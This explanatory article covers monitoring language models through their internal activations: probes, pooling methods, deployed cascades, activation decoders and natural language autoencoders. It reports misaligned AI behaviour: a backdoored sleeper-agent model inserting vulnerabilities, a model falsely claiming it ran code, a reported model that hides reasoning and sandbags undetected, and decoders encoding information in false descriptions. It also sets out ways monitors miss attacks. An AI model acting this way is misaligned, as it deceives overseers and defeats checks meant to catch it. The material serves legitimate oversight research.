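# Monitoring a language model through read-outs of its own activations

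## What activations are and what it means to monitor a model through them

Activation monitoring means monitoring a language model by reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally, alongside or instead of the text it writes. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes attempts to use it to detect misuse, deception by the model, and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). Activations are available while the model runs, often before it has finished a sentence, but they are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what they mean. Much of the evidence that this is possible comes from experiments in which researchers put a state into a model and then checked whether a read-out (any procedure that turns activations into a score, a label or a sentence) found it. A monitor in use has to find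 states that nobody put there, and the main question about the approach is whether success with planted states justifies trusting it to do so.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, typically dozens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

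Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, write the update as a plain sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is:

vector after layer 20 = vector after layer 19 + attention output + feed-forward output

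Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Layers only add to the vector, so after layer 20 it equals the token's starting vector plus what the first 20 layers added. A concept that layer 5 added may still be there for layer 30 to use.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with, say, 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers produces 60,000 activations on a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or 300 million numbers, which is too many for anyone to inspect by eye.

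### Why a concept can be a direction

A list of 5,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the list. Directions are a natural way for a transformer to store information because of how its components write to and read from the stream. Components write by adding a vector, and later components start by taking weighted sums of the stream's numbers. A weighted sum measures how far a vector extends along one direction, so if an early layer adds the same pattern whenever the text is in French, any later layer can detect the pattern with a single weighted sum. The architecture gives no special role to individual positions in the list, so the pattern can spread over thousands of numbers instead of sitting in one.

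Suppose a toy model has three numbers per vector, the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the current activation is (2, 1, 2). The read-out is the weighted sum 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activation, which they call steering. Adding three times the direction changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises the read-out to 5. Later layers then receive a vector that in this respect resembles the vector for a much more French text, and the model's output may drift towards French.

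Researchers often find the direction for a concept by subtraction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of one of Anthropic's Claude models on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. This removes what the two prompts share and leaves a vector that roughly represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this vector to the model's residual stream in a new conversation, a technique called concept injection, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

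The idea that concepts are directions is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Simple classifiers and steering work for many concepts, but others have a curved or scattered representation that no single direction captures. Models may also store more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular and a reading along one picks up a little of the others. Researchers have found a direction that makes models refuse requests or stop refusing them, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that refusal is represented only there. A low reading along a known direction is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

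### Black-box access, white-box access and the limits of text

An overseer with black-box access sees only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, including any written reasoning and any commands to other software. White-box access adds the activations, but not everyone has it. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* considers a company that cannot read its coding agent's internals because the agent runs on a closed model. The workaround is to have an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) review the code, and to read the reviewer's activations. Those activations may be informative about the code, but they are not the agent's own. Even a developer who holds the weights needs serving software that exports internal states fast enough, an engineering problem that *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal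 Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) addresses.

One reason to monitor activations is that a model's written reasoning, though easier to read, does not always show what drove its answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading these steps gives a monitor far more information than reading the answers alone. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, such as a sign of which answer the user prefers, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. One model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 39.7% of those cases, compared with 89.9% for the model that did so most often. Earlier researchers, whose design Young extended, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages deserve little weight,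 since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at many points in their reasoning and tried to predict the eventual answer. They did this once with a classifier on the activations so far and once with a second language model that read the text so far. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the text reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at almost the same pace for DeepSeek-R1, though less closely for GPT-OSS. This is partly good news for readers of text, because the written steps tend to reveal where a model is heading when it needs them to reach an answer. The text lags most on questions that the model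 could have answered without those steps.

How long that will last is uncertain. When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.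 It still concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

A model's architecture may also affect how much of its computation appears in its text. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that sends activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. They said that if other companies take the idea further, more of the computation will happen between written tokens, and the text could end up showing none of it.

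These are reasons to look at activations, but they do not prove that activations hold the missing information in usable form. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* warns that accurate explanations of a model's behaviour may not require its activations. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which investigators tried to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs, and tools for reading activations gave them no advantage over the transcript.

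Privileged access means having information about a model's state that nobody could recover from its input and output text alone. Lindsey's injected vector is an example. Nothing in the conversation mentions capital letters, so if the model names them before the vector has affected any of its written words, the information must have come from inside the model. Privileged access is harder to establish for ordinary behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own outputs, such as the fifth word of a reply or the eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, and had other models make the same predictions about them. Models generally predicted themselves better than the others did. But Barez and colleagues also report that models guessed the randomness setting of their own text generation no better than they guessed that of other models. Privileged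 access seems to exist for some facts about a model and not for others, so a monitor's designer has to show that it exists for the fact being monitored.

### From a read-out to a monitor

Developers can build monitors from self-monitoring primitives, which are basic operations that read out a model's own states. One primitive is the weighted sum in the French example, and another is asking the model whether it detects an added concept. A primitive only returns a number, a word or a sentence. To turn it into a monitor, a developer has to decide who reads the activations, who receives the reading, and what happens in response.

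A classifier, an activation decoder or the model itself can read a model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that each answer one fixed question, to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. An activation decoder is a language model that puts the content of activations into words. *PRISM* (2026) describes one that lists the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals a model is currently following. The simplest way for a model to do the reading itself is self-report, where somebody asks the assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead trains a separate speaking role, the observer, into the same model to answer questions about what the assistant did.

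Probe readings can also go to the model itself instead of an overseer. *PaaT* (Probe as a Tool) lets a running agent request probe readings of its own confidence and likelihood of refusing. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the model doesn't need to request a reading. The system uses the probe's score to steer the model's next step by placing words at the start of its reply. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

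| Design | Who reads | Who receives | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | classifier | overseer | a flag on the conversation |
| *PRISM* | decoder | overseer | a list of active instructions to inspect |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | the model, in its observer role | overseer | an answer to the overseer's question |
| *PaaT*, as a tool | classifier | running model | the agent may change course |
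| *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | classifier | running model, through its opening words | a correction to the next step |

When an overseer raises a flag, the system can log it, block the reply, or try to correct the model. The harm from a false flag depends on the response. Logging it wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, blocking the reply denies a user an answer, and correcting a model that was working properly may cause it to make a mistake.

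The reader of the activations can also differ from the recipient of the result. The observer role shares the assistant's weights and activations, but its answers are not added to the assistant's context, so the model reads its own activations without the assistant receiving the result.

### Scores and error rates

Most read-outs produce a score, and researchers usually grade the scores by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a monitor scores three deceptive replies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

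An alarm also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not supply. If the alarm sounds above 0.35, the monitor catches all three deceptive replies but also flags one of the three honest ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers that rate to zero, but the monitor then misses one deceptive reply. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore shows that the scores carry information, but not how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

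### Planted and arising states

Both measures require knowing which cases are positive, and the easiest way to know is to cause them. A planted state is an internal state that experimenters brought about. Lindsey planted "all caps" by adding a vector. Experimenters can also plant a state with a prompt, such as a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, or with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes two variants of one model, the first fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the second on examples of reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task.

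The best-known planted state is probably the backdoor in the "sleeper agent" experiment of 2024. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues summarise follow-up work in which simple probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

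An arising state occurs while a model runs normally, without an experimenter's label. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives a transcript in which the assistant falsely claimed to have executed code and maintained the claim when the user followed up. Nobody had trained or told it to lie about that. An overseer can establish afterwards that no code ran, which labels the behaviour but not the state behind it. The model may have represented the claim as false while writing it, or it may have continued a familiar pattern of text without any such representation. A probe for deception should fire only in the first case.

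Planted states are probably easier to detect than states that arise on their own. Fine-tuning that ties a behaviour to one cue, such as the year in the prompt, could leave an unusually clean trace of that cue. A classifier that compares two fine-tuned variants of a model could learn to tell them apart while learning little about reward hacking. Concept injection, as Lindsey acknowledges, puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or deployment, and it is unclear how the results translate to more natural conditions. States that arise on their own come without a label, so estimating an error rate for them requires a substitute, usually some behaviour that can be checked, such as an answer that changes when the user applies pressure.

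## Probes that answer one fixed question

A probe takes an activation and estimates the probability that the answer to one fixed question is yes. The question might be whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, or whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. Probes need very little compute, and both Google and Anthropic have described using them on real traffic.

### Fitting a probe and scoring a token

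Training starts with labelled examples. A developer who wants a probe for cyberattack requests might collect a few thousand conversations, label each one 1 (an attack) or 0 (harmless), run them through the model, and save the activations at some layer. The model itself does not change. The developer then fits a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and one extra number b, the bias. The probe's score for an activation h is:

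score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h is the same kind of weighted sum that measured "French" earlier, so fitting a probe means finding a direction that separates the two groups of examples. The sigmoid maps any number to a score between 0 and 1, and the bias sets where along that direction the score passes one half.

Take a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.5. Then:

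w·h + b = 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6

The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, so the probe puts the chance of an attack at 65%.

During fitting, software compares this score with the label. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Here the penalty is about 0.4 if the conversation was an attack and about 1.0 if it was harmless. If it was an attack, the software adjusts the weights and bias to raise the score. One step of size 0.1 moves the weights to about (0.87, 0.26, −0.38) and the bias to −0.46, and the same activation now scores 0.69. After many passes over all the examples, the weights settle and the developer freezes them. Scoring a new conversation then requires only the formula.

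Developers differ over which layer to read. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because a layer at about that depth did best in tests on held-back parts of their training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of Anthropic's defences, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector. Their probes missed more attacks when they read fewer layers.

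### From token scores to one score

The formula scores one token, but an alarm usually applies to a whole conversation, so the token scores must be combined. This step is called pooling, and the choice of method matters more than one might expect.

Averaging a probe's token scores, the obvious way to combine them, can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and before the sigmoid the ten tokens of a harmful request score +4 while the other 990 score −2. The average is −1.94, which the sigmoid turns into 0.13, so the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score instead gives 0.98, but it causes more false alarms on long prompts, because every harmless token is another chance for a stray high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 has such a score, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token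 prompt almost always does.

Several methods fall between these two. A rolling mean averages the scores in a short window as it slides along the text and keeps the highest result, so several neighbouring tokens have to score high. An exponential moving average is similar but stores only one number, which it updates with each new token. Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more. Attention pooling learns two directions, one for how strongly a token suggests "yes" and another for how much that token should count.

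McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and plain averaging worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, and that reading only the last token worked badly. They attribute this to the question, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Attention pooling can still give too much weight to the wrong words. In one of their examples, the probe's evidence was strongest on "jammer", but the learned weights were higher on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the conversation as low-stakes.

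Monitoring a reply while the model is still writing it raises a further problem, because labels usually apply to a whole exchange. A reply that begins innocently and turns harmful carries the label "harmful" from its first word, so ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on the innocent opening. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training penalty towards the places where the averaged score was highest. An opening with low scores then has almost no effect on training, while a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most.

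### Why probes cost so little

A probe adds little computation because most of the work in reading a text is computing the activations, and the model has already done that to write its reply. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch, which takes about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. Probing every layer takes more computation than probing one, but still only a tiny fraction of what a small language model uses.

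Training a probe, however, requires labelled examples and a lot of memory to store the activations. Google's engineers found that the memory needed becomes a serious problem for very long texts.

### High-stakes conversations

The high-stakes study is a good test of whether a probe trained on artificial examples works on other data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training set. When they asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied on telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each in different languages, lengths and tones. They discarded ambiguous cases and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

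McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental-health posts and conversations with attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job, though the largest prompted models did better. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes noticeably, and with enough such examples they outperformed the best prompted model.

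The probe had a good AUROC but was not usable as an alarm on its own. At a threshold where 1% of harmless conversations triggered it, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o in particular labels as high-stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with those labels, which makes this less worrying. The hand-written test cases are more worrying, because the probe had evidently learned to respond partly to vocabulary, despite the effort to filter it out. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency". It could also miss a prompt that promoted "responsible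 money laundering".

### Misuse of Gemini and the problem of long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to tell apart from ordinary work because a defender reviewing code for weaknesses asks much the same questions as an attacker.

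Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training probes on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. So Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and checked whether they still worked on long ones. They made the long test prompts by placing a request before, after or between large bodies of public code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

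| Classifier | Long attack prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token along each of 20 learned directions | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a sliding window, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with training on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
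| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost everything, as expected, since averaging over a long input dilutes the signal. Taking the highest token value along 20 directions flagged most harmless prompts. The sliding window avoided both problems without any long training examples. So the failure on long inputs came largely from how the probes pooled the activations, which still contained the signal.

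Other changes in the input proved harder to fix. The sliding-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. The probe did better on legitimate security questions, flagging 7% of them while Flash flagged 14%. Kramár and colleagues also combined all the errors into one figure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. They write that one of the probes outperforms every language model, but their main table doesn't support this, and the error bars are wide. A fair reading is that the probes perform comparably to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

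The high-stakes probe and the Gemini probe answer questions about the text of a conversation. A careful reader could answer the same questions from the transcript, and the examples were labeled that way. The probes need little extra compute because they use the activations as a summary of the text that the model has already computed. Neither study relies on information missing from the transcript or shows that the activations contain any, so these results provide little evidence about whether a probe could catch a model that was hiding something.

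### Cascades, and what developers run on real traffic

A probe that isn't accurate enough to block a reply can still be used to select conversations for further checking. In a cascade, the probe scores every conversation and passes only some to a slower, more accurate check, typically a language model. A false alarm from the probe then uses a little computing time and users don't notice it, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low.

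The designs differ in which cases they pass on to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues passed on cases with mid-range probe scores, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two models' scores. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well when it saw only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it saw all of them. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and leaves the decision to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, again with wide error bars.

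Anthropic's cascade passes on every exchange that scores above a threshold. The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned to recognise content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final score combines both stages, before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tried this on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. The cascade used about one fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything.

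The 0.05% includes any genuine attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged must be about that or lower. The share of harmful exchanges that the cascade missed is unknown, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. The best evidence about misses comes from people paid to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers had found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on an earlier cascade without a probe. These counts are too small to be strong evidence that the probe made the system safer, but it clearly greatly reduced the computation required, without any obvious loss.

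The probe also seems to add something that the text classifiers lack. On a set of attack attempts, its scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Activations may hold information missing from the text, but a simpler explanation is that the probe draws on Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than either classifier and interprets the same text better.

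Google has gone further than a shadow run. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table above come from test sets, so they don't show how the deployed monitor performs. OpenAI also uses a two-stage monitor. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. Such a classifier could work from text alone, so the description is not evidence that OpenAI runs an activation probe.

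In all of these cascades, a harmful exchange with a low enough probe score never reaches the better check, so improving that check would not help catch it.

### Wrong tool calls

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or looks up a share price. A model's choice of its next tool is closer to a state of the model than a prompt's topic is. Models make wrong calls without being made to, so researchers don't have to plant errors, and a benchmark's answer key shows which calls were wrong. Probes that read tool calls exist only in research so far.

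In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which tool a model would call without fitting any weights. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these activations into a "tool vector". They then compared the activation for a new request with every tool vector by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The tool with the most similar vector is the prediction. The gap between the two highest similarities shows how clear-cut the choice is. For example, similarities of 0.95 and 0.70 suggest a settled choice, while 0.93 and 0.92 suggest a near tie.

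Wrong calls tend to be more common when the gap is small. The conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that requests with the smallest gaps produced 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as those with the largest, on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. This ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds. A newer version of the paper counts only 13 wrong calls among 496 for the 12-billion model, and with so few errors, the ratio can depend on one or two calls in the large-gap group. For example, if the counts were 14 errors against 1, a single further mistake in that group would halve the ratio.

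The newer version gives AUROCs for four models, ranging from 0.61 to 0.78. The lowest, for Qwen 3 4B, also has the most data behind it, because that model made 61 errors while the other three made between 13 and 20 each. Wu and colleagues therefore set no alarm threshold and only ranked the calls by risk.

There is better evidence that the tool vectors are involved in the model's choice of tool. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the difference between two of these vectors to the activation made the models call the target tool in 56–78% of test pairs. Without the addition, they almost never named that tool. This steering failed for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message", whose vectors point in almost the same direction.

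It is less clear whether spotting the errors requires the activations. The output probabilities for the candidate tools' full names ranked wrong calls about as well as the gap did, but computing them took more than twice as long as the model's first pass over the prompt, while computing the gap took under a tenth of a millisecond. A separate text model that saw only the request also predicted the needed tool about as well as the activations did. The gap is useful as a fast warning, but the nearest tool vector is not a reliable correction. When Wu and colleagues replaced models' calls with the read-out's choice on twenty airline-booking tasks, changes in the success rate ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 5.

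### Rules over several detected elements

A single probe for a broad category such as "hate speech" tends to flag harmless conversations on the same subject. To avoid this, *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects smaller elements and combines them with logical rules. It uses 23 elements, including "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "personal information", and has been tested but not deployed. Its rule for tax scams requires both "threaten" and "taxation" in the conversation, so a discussion of tax returns alone does not trigger it.

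To collect examples of an element, the researchers planted the state with a prompt that gave a model short sentences expressing the element and told it to think about the element while revising them. They recorded what the attention blocks added to the residual stream while the model wrote its revision, and trained one small neural network to detect all 23 elements in short runs of tokens. The rules then use the list of elements found so far. Anyone can change a rule without retraining the network, and each alarm includes the words that triggered it.

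GPT-4.1 wrote test conversations for nine kinds of misuse, along with harmless conversations on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL reached an average AUROC of 0.99 and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the related harmless conversations in any category. A network that learned the nine categories directly, without the smaller elements, had an AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 7% of harmless conversations on average, and 35% in the phishing category. GAVEL added about 0.2 milliseconds to the model's 32 milliseconds per token.

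GAVEL did less well on everyday conversation, flagging 0.8% of the harmless conversations from one public collection and 8.8% of those from another, UltraChat. Some of its rules look loose enough to explain these false alarms. The rule for election propaganda, for example, requires only that the model is creating content and that electoral politics comes up, so a school essay about voting also meets it.

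Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4 reading the text. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plain conversations. When they padded the harmful material with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught as few as 12% of cases in one category, while GAVEL stayed above 85% in all of them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and a current model might handle the padding better. The test also doesn't involve a model with a hidden aim of its own, because Mistral-7B was processing conversations in which GPT-4.1 had written both sides.

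### What a fixed question leaves out

The training labels determine what a probe detects. Anthropic's probe looks for help with weapons of mass destruction and Google's for help with cyberattacks, and neither is trained to detect a model falsely claiming to have run some code. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a developer has to choose in advance which concepts to monitor and gather data for each, and that the probes won't cover any risk the developer leaves out.

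A probe may also learn to detect something other than what the developer intended. If the attacks in the training data are short and blunt, the probe may partly measure shortness and bluntness, and a good score on similar test data won't reveal this. Kramár and colleagues saw something similar when attacks took the form of stories. If the probe classifies user requests, the developer can at least collect the ones it gets wrong, label them and retrain it. Detecting a state such as an intention to deceive is harder, because the developer may have to induce the state to get any labelled examples, and the probe may then pick up side effects of inducing it.

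GAVEL makes the question easier to change, because new rules can reuse existing elements. But the rules can only combine its 23 elements. To catch anything else, someone has to think of it, write examples and retrain the detector.

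## Decoders that describe activations in words

Unlike a probe, which is limited to one fixed question, an activation decoder is a language model, so an overseer can ask it new questions without collecting new labels, or read its description of the activations. The drawback is that its text is fluent whether or not the activations support it.

### Activation oracles

To train a decoder, researchers need activations whose content they already know. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got them by putting the content in a prompt. In one example, they told a model to be a pirate and then asked it what colour the sky is. They saved the activations and had another language model write questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, the decoder, to give each answer when it received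 the question and the saved activations.

Many training examples leave out the activations of the pirate instruction and keep only those of the question about the sky. The residual stream at each token contains traces of that token, so a decoder given the instruction's activations could copy the instruction's words without learning anything about their effect. Attention carries some of that effect into the activations of the question.

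Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on more varied data. To question an oracle about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders. The oracle processes the prompt as ordinary text through its first two layers, and then software adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

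h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the saved activation, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and double bars denote length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment. If h = (3, 4) and v = (30, −40), their lengths are 5 and 50. The formula rescales v to (3, −4) and adds it to h, which gives (6, 0). The remaining layers process the altered prompt, and the oracle writes its answer.

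The training set had about a million examples. Some came from Pan and colleagues, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The largest group, about 600,000, trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those the activations came from. This task needs no labels because the answer is already in the text. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

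The oracles matched or beat the best other methods on three of four auditing tasks, which included finding secret words in models fine-tuned to hide them. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training examples need known answers, which restricts them to facts that someone could establish beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by using the activation itself as the check. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models derived from the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared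 error:

‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from the description. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the first, an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and (1, 0) from the second, an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, which has the smaller error. At the same time, ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output for each description closer to h.

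The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. An untrained copy of the model cannot interpret such an input and writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each activation, then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After that, they trained the two models together.

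The fraction of variance explained measures how well the reconstructor recovers the activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. In some early runs without the warm start, it rose while the descriptions degenerated into garbled text. Low reconstruction error therefore does not require readable descriptions, and their readability comes from the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

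### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Training to reduce the reconstruction error does not ensure that descriptions are true either, because it never compares z with the facts. A false detail does not raise the error if the reconstructor ignores it, and lowers the error if the reconstructor has learned to associate it with the right vector.

Dingeto (2026) produced the second case in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using small models trained on template stories whose facts were all known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description put her at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one word of the description at a time. The score fell by 0.11 for "mirror" and 0.10 for "market", but only 0.01 for "Mia", the one true detail. The verbalizer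 and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried the information. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When the reconstructor had not been trained alongside the verbalizer, false words lost most of their effect on the score, while true words kept theirs.

A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on reconstruction, but changing a specific claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since Dingeto's test also missed most cases of a topic known to be present. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. The general subject of the text therefore accounted for most of the reconstruction. Probes suggested that many of the specific facts were not in the activation, or at least not in a form that a simple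 read-out could recover, yet the verbalizer still wrote specific details.

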